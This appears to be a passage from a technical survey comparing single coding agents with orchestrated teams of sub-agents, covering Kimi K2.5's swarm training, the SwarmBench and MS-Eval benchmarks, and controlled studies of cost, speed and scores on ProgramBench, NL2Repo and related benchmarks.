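The company Moonshot AI trained its own large model, Kimi K2.5, to start and direct workers. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the resulting team an "agent swarm". The orchestrator has no list of roles to choose from. It invents them for each task, and Kimi's announcement gives "Fact Checker" as an example. (Kimi K2.5 is also a mixture of experts in the original sense, with 384 neural experts in its network, but this has nothing to do with the swarm.)

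During training, the workers are fixed earlier versions of the model, and only the orchestrator learns. Training the workers and orchestrator together would make it hard to assign credit, because a team can succeed despite a bad worker or fail despite several good ones. With fixed workers, the orchestrator can treat their reports like the output of any other tool.

The reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

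The last term, r_perf, measures whether the task was done well. An orchestrator in training tends to do everything itself because it isn't yet good at delegating, so r_parallel rewards it for starting workers. That reward alone would encourage it to start many workers with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards completed assignments. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, after which the reward depends only on r_perf.

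Moonshot also limits the orchestrator's time, measured in "critical steps". The count for each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest worker. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three workers that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 40 = 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator divided the same 62 steps almost evenly, the slowest worker would need 21 and the stage would count as 22. Extra workers help only if they shorten the longest job, as with the bill splitter's critical path.

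The training tasks include wide searches, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads, all hard to finish one step at a time. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with a swarm. But a single agent that discarded old material when its context window filled up scored 74.9%, which is about four fifths of the swarm's gain. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts into a table, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score at least three times as fast, and in some cases more than four times. The comparisons did not hold total computation equal. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each worker up to 100.

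Moonshot did not publish a test of the swarm on programming, and modules that call one another are harder to combine than facts about separate web pages. As a single agent, Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with BOAD's 53.2%, so a stronger model mattered much more there than BOAD's choice of workers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system it found whose developer publicly discloses training the orchestrator this way, but adds that the published details are not enough to reproduce the training.

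### SwarmBench: dividing, delegating and combining

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure orchestration itself, though neither involves writing software. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has eight kinds of task with 50 examples each. Some, such as downloading the right files from a site full of near-duplicates, mainly test how the orchestrator divides a job. Others, such as diagnosing a software failure from logs and measurements, test how it chooses workers. The rest, such as writing a long survey from many papers, test how it combines results.

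To isolate these skills, the harness forbids the orchestrator to use tools or answer the task itself, and hides part of the task from it. The orchestrator creates workers and assigns each a model from a pool of six cheaper ones.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of ten orchestrators, 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Even GPT-5.4 scored only 10 on diagnosing software failures. A judge model also rated the process and, across the models, gave the lowest marks for combining results. This weakness is worrying for software teams because the parts they produce have to work together.

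Kimi K2.5 ran more workers at once than almost any other model but came ninth, with 32.8. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running only a moderate number of workers in parallel. Moonshot's training may not have transferred well to a harness with different rules, or it may have done more to make the model start workers than to make it use them well.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears both as an orchestrator and as a single agent. It averaged 33.1 with a team and 23.8 alone, but did worse with a team on downloading files and diagnosing failures. The team also had an advantage in this comparison because it could use five other models and spend more.

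Gao and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 notes from its earlier runs, including reusable plans, practical tips and a profile of each worker model's strengths. Its score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on diagnosing failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on long texts. The profiles contributed most to these gains. Because the notes came from runs on the same benchmark, some of the improvement may be due to familiarity with its tasks.

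### MS-Eval: knowing when to delegate

SwarmBench requires the orchestrator to delegate, whereas *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets it do the work itself, which is closer to how commercial coding agents operate. The 166 office tasks in *MS-Eval* include managing courses and analysing sales data. Annotators judged that workers would help with 89 of them and that the main agent could handle the other 77 efficiently alone. They also wrote an ideal plan for each task, showing which workers to start and when.

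With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Ding and colleagues compared general workers, such as an explorer and a coder, with specialised ones, such as a financial analyst and a report builder, which had their own prompts and restricted sets of tools. With general workers, the orchestrator failed to delegate in 53% of the tasks where help was appropriate. With specialists this fell to 17%, but unnecessary delegation rose from 9% to 57%. Success hardly differed from that of a single agent. The expert titles seem to have affected how readily the orchestrator delegated much more than how well the team worked.

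In another test, the orchestrator received the annotators' ideal plan for each task and mostly followed it. The team still succeeded about as often as a single agent. It needed about 13% fewer critical steps but cost more than three times as much. On these tasks, better delegation could save time but could not make DeepSeek-V4-Flash more successful.

Other models responded differently. The table shows results with specialised workers. The last two columns compare the team with the same model working alone, on tasks where the orchestrator delegated. The costs cover only completed tasks. The ratios are calculated from normalised scores that Ding and colleagues report.

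| Model | Failed to delegate when useful | Delegated unnecessarily | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 51% | 17% | 1.29 times | 0.96 times |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 16% | 60% | 1.19 times | 1.6 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27% | 51% | 1.05 times | 2.1 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 9% | 65% | 1.03 times | 1.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17% | 57% | 1.02 times | 2.0 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 30% | 0.85 times | 1.9 times |
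| MiniMax-M3 | 80% | 9% | 0.75 times | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 94% | 0.74 times | 2.6 times |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost every time and did worse with a team as a result. Kimi K3, a successor to K2.5, delegated selectively and was the only model to improve on success, steps and cost together. The harness was a modified version of Moonshot's own coding tool, which may have suited Kimi K3. Delegating selectively does not guarantee an improvement, since MiniMax-M3 delegated least and also did worse with a team.

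Some of these differences have nothing to do with the workers. Across all the tasks, Kimi K3 solved about 17 more with the team version, but it had delegated in only 11 of these. Ding and colleagues found that the team version did better than the single agent in 625 cases and worse in 703. The orchestrator had used no workers in 305 of the better cases and 254 of the worse ones. The instructions about delegation may have changed how the orchestrator worked alone, and ordinary variation between runs probably explains some of the rest.

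Where workers did help, they usually kept bulky material out of the orchestrator's context window or ran jobs in parallel. When the team failed a task that the single agent could solve, more than half of the time it was because the orchestrator passed on a worker's mistake. BOAD's team had the same weakness.

### Where the expertise comes from

Workers in the three newer systems are "experts" mostly because of their instructions and their limited view of the task. None of the systems trained a worker in a speciality. BOAD's two workers are one model with different prompts, AgentConductor chooses from ready-made roles, and Kimi K2.5's workers are fixed copies of the same model. In the two systems that use training, only the orchestrator learns.

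The instructions can matter a great deal if they contain a requirement or a useful procedure, but a single agent can often follow them just as well. A separate context is more plausibly a benefit of having several agents, although Kimi K2.5's results show that a single agent can also gain a lot by clearing out its own context. Tools that let a worker run code also matter, although none of these experiments varied the tools alone. The evidence on combining different models in a team is mixed. SwarmBench's orchestrators benefited from knowing their workers' strengths, but Jiawei Xu and colleagues' mixed team did worse on HumanEval than teams with one model.

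For software, it therefore makes sense to give a worker a role when the role changes what the worker can see, run or edit. Training orchestrators is promising, but most of the evidence comes from web searches and short programming problems. Of these systems, only BOAD has results on repairs to real projects, and it only slightly outperformed a single agent with a better prompt.

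## Controlled comparisons of one agent with an orchestrated team

BOAD, AgentConductor and the Kimi swarm each came with their own prompts and harness, so it is hard to tell how much they gained from having several agents. A cleaner test is to run the same coding agent on each task with delegation enabled and with it disabled.

The outcome depends on whether the single agent and the team are given equal time or equal money. An equal-time comparison uses both scores after, say, 20 minutes, regardless of how much the team has spent. An equal-cost comparison uses each side's score once it has spent, say, $3. Equal time matters more to a user in a hurry, and equal cost to a user with a fixed budget.

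### Delegation in Codex on random tasks

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested the delegation built into Codex. They gave a single agent and a team the same task, but the team's version included a sentence that allowed the orchestrator to delegate and to decide how many workers to start, up to 20 at once. Without such a sentence, Codex started no workers. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, or after four hours. The researchers graded copies of the program taken every five minutes, so they could plot the score against time and cost.

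The comparison used 30 tasks drawn at random from NL2Repo and 30 from ProgramBench, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed, the cost and the running time. All costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so for the two newer models they measure token use, not actual bills.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7%, $3.02, 27 min | 70.6%, $11.56, 19 min |
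| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2%, $5.69, 39 min | 77.4%, $18.32, 40 min |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5%, $1.77, 18 min | 71.0%, $5.52, 24 min |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5%, $5.50, 61 min | 84.2%, $14.30, 52 min |

The teams scored 1.2 to 4.7 points higher than the lone agent and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. About half of the largest gain comes from one program, hush, on which the lone agent passed 13% of the tests and the team passed 88%. Chance also has a large effect on the results. When Lyu and colleagues ran the same setup twice on a ProgramBench task, the two scores differed by about 7 points on average. On 10 of the 30 tasks, the team won one repetition of the comparison and lost the other. The team was ahead on average in all four rows, so a small gain is likely, but its size is uncertain.

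At the same elapsed time, the team had an early lead only on NL2Repo, where it had passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for the single agent. NL2Repo's tests check modules separately, so a finished module earns points immediately. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the parts. The orchestrator typically wrote that file about two and a half minutes later than a single agent.

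On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent did better than the team at every budget up to about $23. After each had spent $3, the single agent had passed 68% of the tests, while the team had passed none because it had no working program yet. The team led at higher budgets, but the single agent had usually stopped long before $23, leaving most of the money unspent. Lyu and colleagues did not spend the rest on further attempts by the single agent.

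Teams whose workers used a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored about two points below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more. On NL2Repo, the workers accounted for only 3% of the team's cost, but the orchestrator alone cost 1.6 times as much as the single agent.

The experiment's runs with GPT-5.6 Sol also provide little evidence about dividing a program among several programmers. In one full set of ProgramBench runs, the orchestrators started 331 workers, and only two of them wrote any code for the product. The others mostly tried out the reference program and reported how it behaved. Workers running on GPT-6.1 Sol usually wrote code.

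### Hard programs and the value of checking

On ProgramBench, the median gain was larger for hard tasks than for the rest, so Lyu and colleagues looked at 16 of the benchmark's 18 hard tasks. They suspected that a single agent stopped too early. They read 17 single-agent runs by hand, and in every one the agent had stopped right after one of its own checks passed. When rebuilding skeema, a database tool, the agent had never tested its program with a working database connection.

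To test whether more checking would be enough, the researchers gave a single agent one extra instruction. It had to try every command, option and input format of the reference program and record the results before writing any code, then check its own program against that record before finishing. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary single agent in percentage points, with the median in brackets, and the cost relative to that agent.

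| Model | One agent | Gain with a team | Gain with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 (+4.9), 3.8 times | +6.7 (+1.3), 1.5 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 (+6.7), 3.9 times | +0.8 (+2.5), 1.05 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 (+3.1), 2.8 times | −1.5 (−0.8), 0.9 times |

The clearest case is atlas, a tool for managing the structure of databases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent passed 47% of the tests for $2.20, a team passed 77% for $31.00, and a single agent with the extra instruction passed 75% for $3.80. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and a team added only two percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol worked for an average of 67 minutes before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had probably already done much of the checking that the instruction asks for.

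This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the instruction and the score changed with it. But the benefit was uneven, as the median gain of 1.3 points shows. The instruction also did not help GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, DeepSeek's dsh. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, which have no reference program, Lyu and colleagues told the agent to check every example in the specification instead, and it scored lower on all four.

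Evidence from outside programming also suggests that using workers can help agents find more defects. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviewing material with planted defects. In 1,200 runs with six models, agents reported 49.9% of the defects when they had to work alone and 69.6% when they had to use workers.

Single agents have clearly improved over three generations of models, but the results on the 16 hard tasks do not settle whether the advantage of a team is disappearing. The average gain from using a team fell from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that better single agents leave less for a team to add. Most of the fall comes from six tasks, where the average gain dropped from about 15 points to 3. On the other ten, which also belong to the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points.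 One worker's faulty module also lowered the last average. It made every client call in quinn, a networking library, wait 30 seconds, and the team finished 28 points behind the single agent on that task. Without quinn, the three averages are about 8.1, 7.1 and 4.9.

### Fresh conversations

Early stopping can't explain a gap between two agents that are not allowed to stop. Lyu and colleagues chose three hard tasks and told both sides to continue until a time budget ran out. The tasks were delta, which displays the differences between files, lightningcss, which shrinks web style sheets, and solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language. The single agent had up to 20 hours. The team usually had four, along with an instruction to use workers aggressively and give each its own module. These are the final scores and costs with GPT-5.6 Sol:

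| Task | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| delta | 75.2%, $260 | 91.5%, $1,201 |
| lightningcss | 77.1%, $435 | 77.7%, $269 |
| solar | 66.4%, $128 | 46.0%, $73 |

On delta, the single agent led until each side had spent about $100. By $260 the team had reached 84.0% and was almost nine points ahead. The difference on lightningcss is too small to show which is better. On solar, the single agent led at every budget, and two more team runs also ended below it.

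The single agent may have progressed slowly on delta partly because its conversation was long, whereas a worker starts with an empty one. To test this, Lyu and colleagues took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and had two agents continue from it. One resumed the old conversation, compacting it when necessary. The other started with an empty conversation and did so again every three hours, keeping the code. Across all three tasks, with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the agent that started with an empty conversation was ahead after the first hour. It finished clearly higher in only one of the six cases, delta with GPT-6.1 Sol.

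In that case the resumed agent had become stuck on a detail. In its first hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the reference program were about the colouring of code in different programming languages, although only one of the 173 failing tests involved this. Agents that started afresh read the manual, tried many more features and soon passed more tests. By the time each approach had cost $153, two series of fresh sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, a team working from scratch had reached 90.1%, and the agent that kept its conversation had reached 82.5%.

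This fits the theoretical prediction that smaller contexts should help even when nothing runs in parallel. A user may therefore be able to get the benefit without workers, by clearing the conversation when progress stalls. But with GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, fresh sessions stayed 5.5 to 8.7 points below the team at equal cost.

### Modules, and an interface with no owner

Lyu and colleagues suggest that modularity may explain the remaining gap. With GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, the single agent wrote all 7,728 lines of its program in one file. The team wrote 22 files, none with more than 12% of the code. An agent or worker may find it easier to improve a small file without disturbing the rest of the program.

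This explanation has weaker support than the other two, because the researchers only observed the difference in structure. The team's lead was small or negative where the single agent also wrote modules, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on lightningcss and solar. But GPT-5.6 Sol put everything in one file on lightningcss and still matched the team. On delta, Lyu and colleagues also gave a single agent without workers the team's instructions, including the advice to split the work into modules. After four hours, this agent had passed 57.6% of the tests, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary single agent and 67.9% for the team. The advice therefore explains at most about a quarter of the team's lead, though an agent can ignore advice about structure.

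Dividing a program does not make it safe to edit. Programs often got worse when an agent changed code that every input passes through, usually by adding an error check that also rejected valid input. Of the breaks whose cause Lyu and colleagues could identify, 15 of 22 in team runs and 15 of 27 in single-agent runs were of this kind. Teams broke their programs more often, and their breaks made more tests fail. Two of 30 long team runs ended with a program that did not build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs.

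On solar, the orchestrator added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which every Solidity import line contains. The orchestrator then ran 27 tests, which all passed because they were one-line programs. The ledger worker's old rule against negative amounts would have caused the same type of failure in the bill splitter. Only six of the 15 breaks in team runs involved an edit or call to a worker's code, so workers were not the main cause. Testing new inputs after each change to shared code would have been more useful here than repeating old ones.

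The team's rebuild of Lua went wrong at a boundary between modules. The orchestrator wrote the core of the interpreter and gave each of nine standard libraries to a different worker. Libraries that the core only has to call worked well and passed a few tests that the single agent's version failed. The libraries for debugging and coroutines (functions that can pause and resume) also have to call back into the core and read its call stack, the record of which functions are running. The orchestrator's core did not provide that access, and no worker had the job of adding it. The team passed 90.1% of the tests and the single agent 94.5%. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, 69 needed the call stack. Each side had only one run, and the single agent had four hours while the team had two, but the cause is fairly clear because the failures were concentrated at one interface.

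### The same experiment with Claude Code

Lyu and colleagues repeated parts of the study with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, using ten tasks from each benchmark. On ProgramBench, the team averaged 95.5% and the single agent 90.7%, but the team cost 3.1 times as much. Almost all of the difference came from three tasks (delta, solar and lightningcss), on which the team scored 13 to 19 points higher. On six easier tasks, the orchestrator started at most two workers, and the team and the single agent scored within two points of each other. On NL2Repo, the team scored 90.5% and the single agent 94.4%, mainly because the team left out some helper functions on one task.

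Opus 5.5 also benefited from more time. In six pairs of runs on delta and solar, the team was ahead in every pair after two hours, but a single agent given four hours reached about the same average score. In longer runs, where the single agent had eight hours and the team had four, the team finished with higher scores on both tasks at about twice the cost. That differs from the result for solar in Codex.

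Lyu and colleagues ran each Claude Code setup three times per task for the six shorter pairs, but only once for the random tasks and the longer runs. Most of the Codex comparisons rest on one to three runs. The researchers chose the three long tasks deliberately, and picked delta because it had shown a large gain from workers. Those tasks are therefore useful for studying how workers can help, but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

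### Three products on 354 tasks

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) covered many more tasks in less detail. They ran Codex (GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3) on 354 tasks, once with delegation on and once with it off. The 2,124 runs cost $20,780. Both settings had the same time limit, but a team could spend more.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, NL2Repo, ProgramBench, RepoZero and LoopsBench. RepoZero requires translating code into another language, and LoopsBench requires a long series of dependent changes to a project. The table shows the share of tasks fully solved, first without and then with delegation.

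| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | 71% → 71% | 83% → 59% | 77% → 59% |
| RepoZero (150) | 40% → 41% | 43% → 27% | 37% → 39% |
| NL2Repo (26) | 35% → 58% | 58% → 65% | 58% → 46% |
| ProgramBench (50) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| LoopsBench (28) | 21% → 25% | 7% → 21% | 25% → 25% |

With delegation, Codex solved eight more tasks in total, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Code solved 42 fewer and Kimi Code 19 fewer, and both losses are statistically significant. Token use rose to between 1.41 times (Claude Code) and 3.31 times (Codex) the single-agent level. Average running time also rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Even when both the single agent and the team solved a task, the team was faster only 28% of the time.

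Li and colleagues argue that delegation helps more as programs get larger. Averaged over the three products, the share of tests passed changed by −8.3 points on RepoZero, about zero on NL2Repo, +1.2 on ProgramBench and +4.3 on LoopsBench, in order of increasing program size. But Claude Code accounts for nearly all of the loss on RepoZero, and the benchmarks differ in much more than program size. On LoopsBench, Claude Code improved from two solved tasks to six.

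They also take tasks that only a team solved as a sign that delegation extends what an agent can do. But each setting was run only once, so luck could easily produce the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Codex solved nine tasks only with delegation and nine others only without it.

Time limits make the ProgramBench results hard to interpret. Claude Code and Kimi Code passed less than 2% of the tests in either setting, and their runs typically lasted close to the 40-minute limit. In one Kimi Code run, the orchestrator had to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes it divided 22 commands among 20 workers, assuming they had two hours. Eighteen were still working at the deadline, and the unfinished program passed 92 of 440 tests. The same division might have worked with a longer limit.

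Li and colleagues then examined 131 pairs of runs in which the team had done better. In one, eight workers wrote the packaging files and checks for a text-extraction library while the orchestrator wrote the main algorithm. Dividing the work this way cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds. In another, a worker and the orchestrator separately rebuilt the same game, and the orchestrator combined the best parts of both versions. Workers also sometimes found a mistake early enough for the orchestrator to fix it. In all these cases, the orchestrator had time to use what the workers produced.

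### Other tasks and other kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It used eight or nine models, all now outdated, and allowed the single agent and each team the same maximum number of steps in total. The table gives average scores for the single agent and the orchestrated team.

| Task | One agent | Orchestrated team |
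|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| Repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% |

Workers could research different parts of a financial question independently. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depended on the one before, so the team used up its steps on messages about work that one agent could do in three moves. The two computing benchmarks had only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, so small differences on them mean little.

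Kim and colleagues also estimated that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This does not always hold. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored well below 45%, yet the orchestrated team did worse. On the three ProgramBench tasks where a team helped Opus 5.5 most, the model had passed 63% to 77% of the tests alone. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the 45% threshold, because Kim and colleagues mostly counted whole tasks rather than tests. Even so, an agent that passes most of a program's tests may still have a lot of separate work left to delegate.

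Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six published team designs with a single agent, all on the older model GPT-4.1. Across ten benchmarks, the single agent scored 76.7%. One design reached 79.7% with 1.27 times the tokens, and the other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent. The results for code were different. In a design called Jarvis, a controller plans the task and passes the parts to executors, much like an orchestrator. Jarvis scored 88.8% on HumanEval and 75.1% on MBPP, compared with 85.0% and 68.5% for the single agent, and used less than half as many tokens. Neither test involves building a large program.

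In machine-learning engineering, an agent must train a model on supplied data and can try many methods. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave every arrangement 24 hours, the same hardware and the same model, GLM 5.2. They counted how often each arrangement's result would have won a medal in the original human competition.

| Arrangement | Medal rate |
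|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% |
| One agent that may delegate | 45.2% |
| Three separate agents | 52.4% |
| Three agents that exchange messages | 33.3% |

With only 14 tasks, the differences between the first three rows could be due to chance, but the agents that exchanged messages did clearly worse. Three separate agents sometimes produced a better model than one agent would have, but they gained little because their own test scores were a poor guide to which model to submit.

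Brilliantov and colleagues also tested four elaborate open-source harnesses, some of which direct several agents. With the strongest models, a single long session matched or beat all of them. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one harness did slightly better than the single session. All the agents in a run shared one GPU, so working in parallel could help less than it would in ordinary programming.

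### Where the results agree and differ

Across the studies of whole coding agents, delegation usually costs much more and brings little benefit on an average task. On the small repairs in SWE-bench Verified, neither Kim and colleagues' teams nor any of the three products that Li and colleagues tested did better than a single agent. The most promising results come from large jobs, such as the hard ProgramBench tasks and LoopsBench. But Samway and colleagues, who built their own team in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found the largest gains on easy ProgramBench tasks.

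The results for speed conflict. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the team of agents finished NL2Repo tasks in about three quarters of the single agent's time, but all three products that Li and colleagues tested took longer with delegation. This may be partly because agents delegate in very different ways. On hard LoopsBench tasks, Claude Code started an average of 134 workers per task, while Codex rarely had more than three running at once. GPT-5.6 Sol's workers mostly investigated, while Opus 5.5's often wrote code. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 had the same permission to delegate but started no workers on delta and solar. A result for one product may therefore not hold for another, or for the same product with its next model.

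### What rebuilding a program leaves out

ProgramBench and NL2Repo fix the program's requirements before the agent starts. In ordinary development, users change their minds, and a change may affect code assigned to several workers. Neither benchmark measures how much effort a team needs to divide its work again.

On ProgramBench, much of the benefit of checking depended on the reference program, which a team building something new won't have. Many real projects do have tests that developers can run, though. Lyu and colleagues let the single agent and the teams see 93 of the 461 tests for one NL2Repo library, sqlparse. On the remaining tests, the single agent scored 86.7% and two teams scored 86.1% and 87.0%. Without the visible tests, the single agent had averaged 71.5% and the teams 82.0%. This is only one library, but the result suggests that good tests can close a gap that would otherwise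 seem to require more agents.

Hidden tests measure what a program does but not how easy it is to change. If modular code is easier to maintain, these scores undervalue the teams that wrote it. Nobody has checked this by asking developers or agents to extend the finished programs. Similarity to the original program is a poor substitute for such a test, because good software can also have tangled dependencies. In the original delta, 49 of the 76 files depend on one another in a single cycle.

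Most programming work also starts from existing code, which brings old decisions and dependencies that the orchestrator did not choose. Among the long tasks, those in LoopsBench come closest to this. Delegation raised the share of tests passed there by 3 to 6 percentage points in all three products, but that result rests on 28 tasks with one run per setting, and the teams used 1.4 to 4.5 times as many tokens.

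## Experiments on team size, stage of delegation and choice of model

In products such as Codex and Claude Code, the orchestrator decides when to delegate, how many workers to start and what tasks to give them. A poor result could therefore mean either that teams do not help or that the orchestrator set its team up badly. Some researchers have built their own harnesses to change one of these choices at a time. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway and colleagues did this on all 200 ProgramBench tasks.

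### Team design as a spending decision

Samway and colleagues treat a team as a way of spending a budget. A design consists of the orchestrator's model, the workers' model, the number of workers and the stage of the work that the orchestrator delegates. The best design for a given budget is the one with the highest average score among those that cost no more than the budget. Testing every combination would be too expensive, so the researchers varied one choice at a time and carried the most efficient option into the next experiment. They define efficiency as

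η = (R_team − R_one) / (C_team − C_one)

where R is the average score, C is the total cost, and "one" refers to a single agent. They express it in points gained per extra $100. For example, one team scored 5.7 points more than a single agent and cost $0.74 more per task, or $148 more over the 200 tasks. Its efficiency was therefore about 3.8 points per $100.

The measure shows what a team gained for its extra spending, but not what a single agent could have achieved with the same money. It can also be high merely because the extra spending was small. One team had an efficiency of 51 because it gained 2.4 points for less than $5 extra over the whole benchmark.

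The harness lets the orchestrator run commands, start workers (normally up to five) and resume earlier ones. All the agents share one workspace, but a worker sees only its work order, not the full task. The main experiments used three GPT-5.6 models at medium reasoning effort: Sol, the cheaper Terra and the much cheaper Luna. Each setup ran three times on every task.

### Delegating only the planning

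Samway and colleagues divide the work into planning, implementation and verification. An orchestrator that delegated only planning sent workers to explore the reference program and report how it behaved, then wrote and checked all the code itself. The table shows scores out of 100 for runs in which every agent used Sol and the orchestrator waited for its workers. The single agent received similar instructions to plan, build and check in turn.

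| Delegated stage | Score | Cost per task | Minutes | Points per extra $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one agent) | 57.7 | $0.38 | 2.5 | |
| Planning | 63.4 | $1.12 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Implementation | 59.6 | $0.78 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Verification | 60.0 | $1.07 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| All three | 63.1 | $2.29 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

Orchestrators that delegated only planning matched the score of those that delegated every stage, at half the cost. In an average pass through the 200 tasks, orchestrators that delegated every stage sent 794 work orders before the first edit to the code, similar to the 674 sent by those that delegated only planning. The orchestrators that delegated every stage then sent about 830 more, which did not raise the score.

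"Planning" here mostly means investigation. It divides well, because several workers can try different commands and options at the same time.

The result depends on the model. In teams made up entirely of Terra agents, full delegation scored 53.6, compared with 50.9 for planning alone, but cost 2.4 times as much. Planning alone was still more efficient, though it no longer matched the best score.

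The best stage to delegate also depends on the task. On the 16 Python libraries of Commit0-Lite, implementation was the most effective single stage to delegate in eight of ten settings. Each library comes with its file layout, placeholders for the missing functions and all the tests, so agents have little to discover and can check their work easily. The remaining work is to write many fairly independent functions, which workers can do in parallel. The evidence is weak, because each setting ran only once and Sol already had a perfect score on 12 of the 16 libraries. Still, it makes sense that extra workers should help most at the stage that holds the project back. The bill splitter has a written interface and contract tests, so it is closer to Commit0 than to ProgramBench.

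### Orchestrators that do not wait

Letting an orchestrator continue while its workers run should save time. Samway and colleagues compared this with making it wait, using two sets of instructions. The minimal version only explained how the tools worked and told the orchestrator to give workers separate tasks. The detailed version also set out the three stages and told it to collect every worker's report before moving on. The single agent received a corresponding version without the parts about workers.

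| Instructions | One agent | Team, orchestrator waits | Team, orchestrator continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.1, $0.24, 1.9 min | 61.8, $1.28, 6.5 min | 55.9, $0.91, 2.6 min |
| Detailed | 57.7, $0.38, 2.5 min | 63.1, $2.29, 9.5 min | 63.2, $2.55, 7.6 min |

With minimal instructions, an orchestrator that kept working finished much sooner than one that waited for its workers, but scored about six points lower. Samway and colleagues read some of these runs and found that the orchestrator often relied on incomplete findings, or declared the program finished while workers were still investigating. As a result, some investigations never influenced the program. An orchestrator that waits can't make this mistake, because it receives each report before its next step. The detailed instructions removed the difference in score.

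In the same table, detailed instructions raised the single agent's score by 5.6 points and added $0.14 to the cost of each task. The single agent with these instructions also beat the team that had minimal instructions and an orchestrator that did not wait, at less than half the cost.

### Cheap workers under a strong orchestrator

Luna costs about a twentieth as much as Sol per input token and a seventeenth as much per output token. The next table compares Sol and Luna workers under a Sol orchestrator that kept working while they ran. For comparison, a single Sol agent scored 57.7 and cost $0.38.

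| Delegated stage | Sol workers | Luna workers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 63.6, $1.24 | 60.5, $0.50 |
| Implementation | 59.3, $0.84 | 56.3, $0.45 |
| Verification | 59.1, $1.15 | 58.1, $0.48 |
| All three | 63.2, $2.55 | 58.1, $0.72 |

The team scored 5.9 points higher than the single agent with Sol planners, for an extra $0.86, and 2.8 points higher with the cheaper Luna planners, for an extra $0.12. Luna planners therefore provided 47.5% of the gain for about 14% of the added cost. With cheap implementers, the team scored lower than a single agent.

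This is probably because the orchestrator can check a planner's report against the reference program or ignore it, whereas an implementer's code becomes part of the product unless the orchestrator notices its faults. But cheap workers do not always help. Lyu and colleagues' Codex teams did slightly worse than a single agent when their workers ran on Luna. Their single agent worked for much longer, so it may already have found most of what Luna could report.

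The choice of orchestrator mattered more than the choice of workers. With Luna planners, the team scored 42.5 under a Luna orchestrator, 51.6 under Terra and 60.5 under Sol. A single Sol agent beat the best team of Terra agents, which scored 54.5. The Terra team cost $1.08 per task, nearly three times as much as the Sol agent. For this kind of task, a Terra user should probably pay for a stronger model before paying for a team.

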